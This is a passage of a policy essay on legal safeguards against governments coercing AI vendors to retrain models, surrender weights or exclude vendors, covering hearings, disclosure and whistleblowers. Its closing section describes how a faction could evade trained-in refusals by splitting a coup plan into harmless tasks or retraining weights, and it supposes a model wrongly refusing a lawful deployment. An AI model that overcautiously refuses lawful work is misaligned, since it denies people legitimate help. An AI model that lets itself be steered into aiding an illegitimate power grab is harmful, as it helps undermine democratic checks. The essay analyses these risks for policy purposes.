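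**Hearings and written reasons.** In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled on the government's labelling of Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, as a "Chinese military company". According to the Northern District of California's summary of that case, the government must normally notify a company before applying such a label, disclose its unclassified evidence and let the company reply in writing. It can skip these steps only if it shows a particular need for urgency. Five weeks later the D.C. Circuit accepted notice after the fact for Anthropic.

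A new law could limit that exception, for example by ending an urgent exclusion after 14 days unless the agency had heard the vendor's response. With a similar aim, an amendment from George Whitesides, a California Democrat, on the House Armed Services Committee's list for the defence bill would make the department notify domestic suppliers with security-cleared facilities and let them respond. Anthropic had such a clearance, but a newer vendor might not. According to the amendment's summary, the duty applies when the department "identifies and acts on" a risk, so notice could arrive together with the penalty.

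A broader attempt failed in March, when a House committee voted down an amendment to the Defense Production Act that Representative Sam Liccardo had proposed in response to Anthropic's blacklisting. The vote split along party lines, according to Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026). Warren Davidson, a Republican, called the amendment "out of place" in a normally bipartisan bill and said that Congress had not yet worked out what to do about AI.

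Congress could require the government to hold a hearing with the vendor and get a judge's approval before using the Defense Production Act, or any other law, to make the vendor retrain a model or surrender its weights. The hearing could be secret when the facts are classified. In an emergency, surveillance law lets officials begin monitoring a suspect and apply to a court within seven days. The same exception would be dangerous for weights, because a later ruling cannot recover a copy that officials have already made.

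Federal judges serve for life, so a faction would need years to replace most of them. But it might need only one friendly judge if it could choose where to apply for approval. Randomly assigning each application to a panel of three judges would make it harder to pick a friendly one. Requiring court approval would not stop a vendor from altering its model after a private telephone call.

The procurement laws that the department used against Anthropic already require it to notify congressional committees of a designation. *Guthrie, Pallone Introduce Bill to Increase Oversight of FCC Covered List* (Neenan, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would go further for foreign equipment. The Federal Communications Commission would have to tell Congress before it bans a product, and Congress could nullify the ban. Congress could apply the same idea to domestic AI vendors. But the Supreme Court held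 in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can cancel an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president may veto.

Secret notice achieves even less. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller attended a classified briefing on the Bush administration's warrantless surveillance programme. He wrote by hand to Vice President Cheney that he could not evaluate the programme or consult his staff about it, and he put a copy of the letter in a safe. The public learned of the programme more than two years later, from the *New York Times*. Notice would be more useful if members of both parties received it, could bring cleared experts and could vote to publish it.

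A disclosure law could make vendors and agencies record and publish every request to alter a model, cut off a customer or hand over weights, including requests made by telephone. Other vendors would then know that someone had refused, and courts would have evidence if a penalty followed. The law would need exceptions for warrants and for warnings about spies. Companies already report how many national security letters they receive, but only in broad ranges. With demands to alter a model, the public would learn something from even one reported case.

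Within 30 days of making a demand, an agency could publish what kind of demand it was and give the details to its inspector general, who investigates misconduct inside the agency. This would be too slow in the last week of an election campaign, so the vendor could have the right to publish at once if a demand would affect an election.

Only an authorised contracting officer can sign a federal contract, so an honest officer can delay a politically motivated purchase by refusing to sign. Officials have a harder time stopping an agency from designating a vendor a supply-chain risk. Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, the agency's head makes that decision after a recommendation from its chief acquisition officer and chief information officer. Congress could require the recommendation to come from career staff whom the head can dismiss only for misconduct.

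Legal job protections do not always keep officials in their posts. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Defense Department's, without giving Congress the notice the law required. That September a judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general. Elected governments also have good reason to want the power to dismiss officials, because career staff may obstruct policies that voters chose. A rule that protects only officials who refuse to certify false reasons would be easier to defend than general immunity from dismissal.

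Outsiders may be unable to find any trace of a secret change to a model, so employees could be the only people able to report it. Whistleblower law already gives defence contractors' employees some protection if they report lawbreaking or abuse of authority to Congress, an inspector general or certain other officials. That law doesn't protect them if they go to a newspaper, and an employee who suffers retaliation may have to wait 210 days before suing.

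Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act, a bill on AI in weapons introduced in June, would add confidential and anonymous channels for personnel who report misuse of AI or violations of civil liberties. It would also make the department keep records of how it selected targets, which a whistleblower could cite as evidence. These channels help only if the person who receives the report is independent. A report to both parties' leaders in Congress would be harder to suppress than one to an inspector general the president has just appointed. An engineer who leaked a classified order to the press could still go to prison.

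**Refusal trained into the model.** Developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and train the models to follow them. Anthropic's document for Claude, which it calls a constitution, tells the model not to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power, including Anthropic itself. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such seizures have traditionally needed. Claude is to consider whether the power is being gained through a fair process, whether courts and elections can still check the people gaining it, and whether those people rely on concealment. Forethought's paper on AI-enabled coups also recommends training models to refuse this kind of help.

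Training models to refuse such requests can work inside a classified system that the vendor cannot see, before any judge or journalist knows of the request. But it is easy to evade. A faction could divide its plan into harmless-looking tasks, such as scheduling trucks and listing addresses, because a model has only the information the user gives it. The faction could also retrain a copy of the weights to remove the refusals. And if every vendor used nearly the same training, one way around it might work on all their models.

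A model could also wrongly refuse to help with a lawful deployment. In 1957 President Eisenhower sent troops to Little Rock, Arkansas, to enforce a court order that admitted black students to a school. A model asked to help might refuse because a president was using soldiers against a state's elected governor, without taking the court order into account. Developers would need to test models on lawful deployments like this one as carefully as on coups.

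Under the D.C. Circuit's broad reading of "manipulate", a vendor that trains its model to refuse to help with a coup may give a secretary of war a lawful reason to exclude that vendor. Congress could amend the 2018 law so that the word does not cover behaviour the vendor has disclosed. The department would then know of the refusals in advance and could object to any that would hinder lawful work. A faction that objected to the other refusals would have to ask for a model that would help detain legislators or seize ballots.
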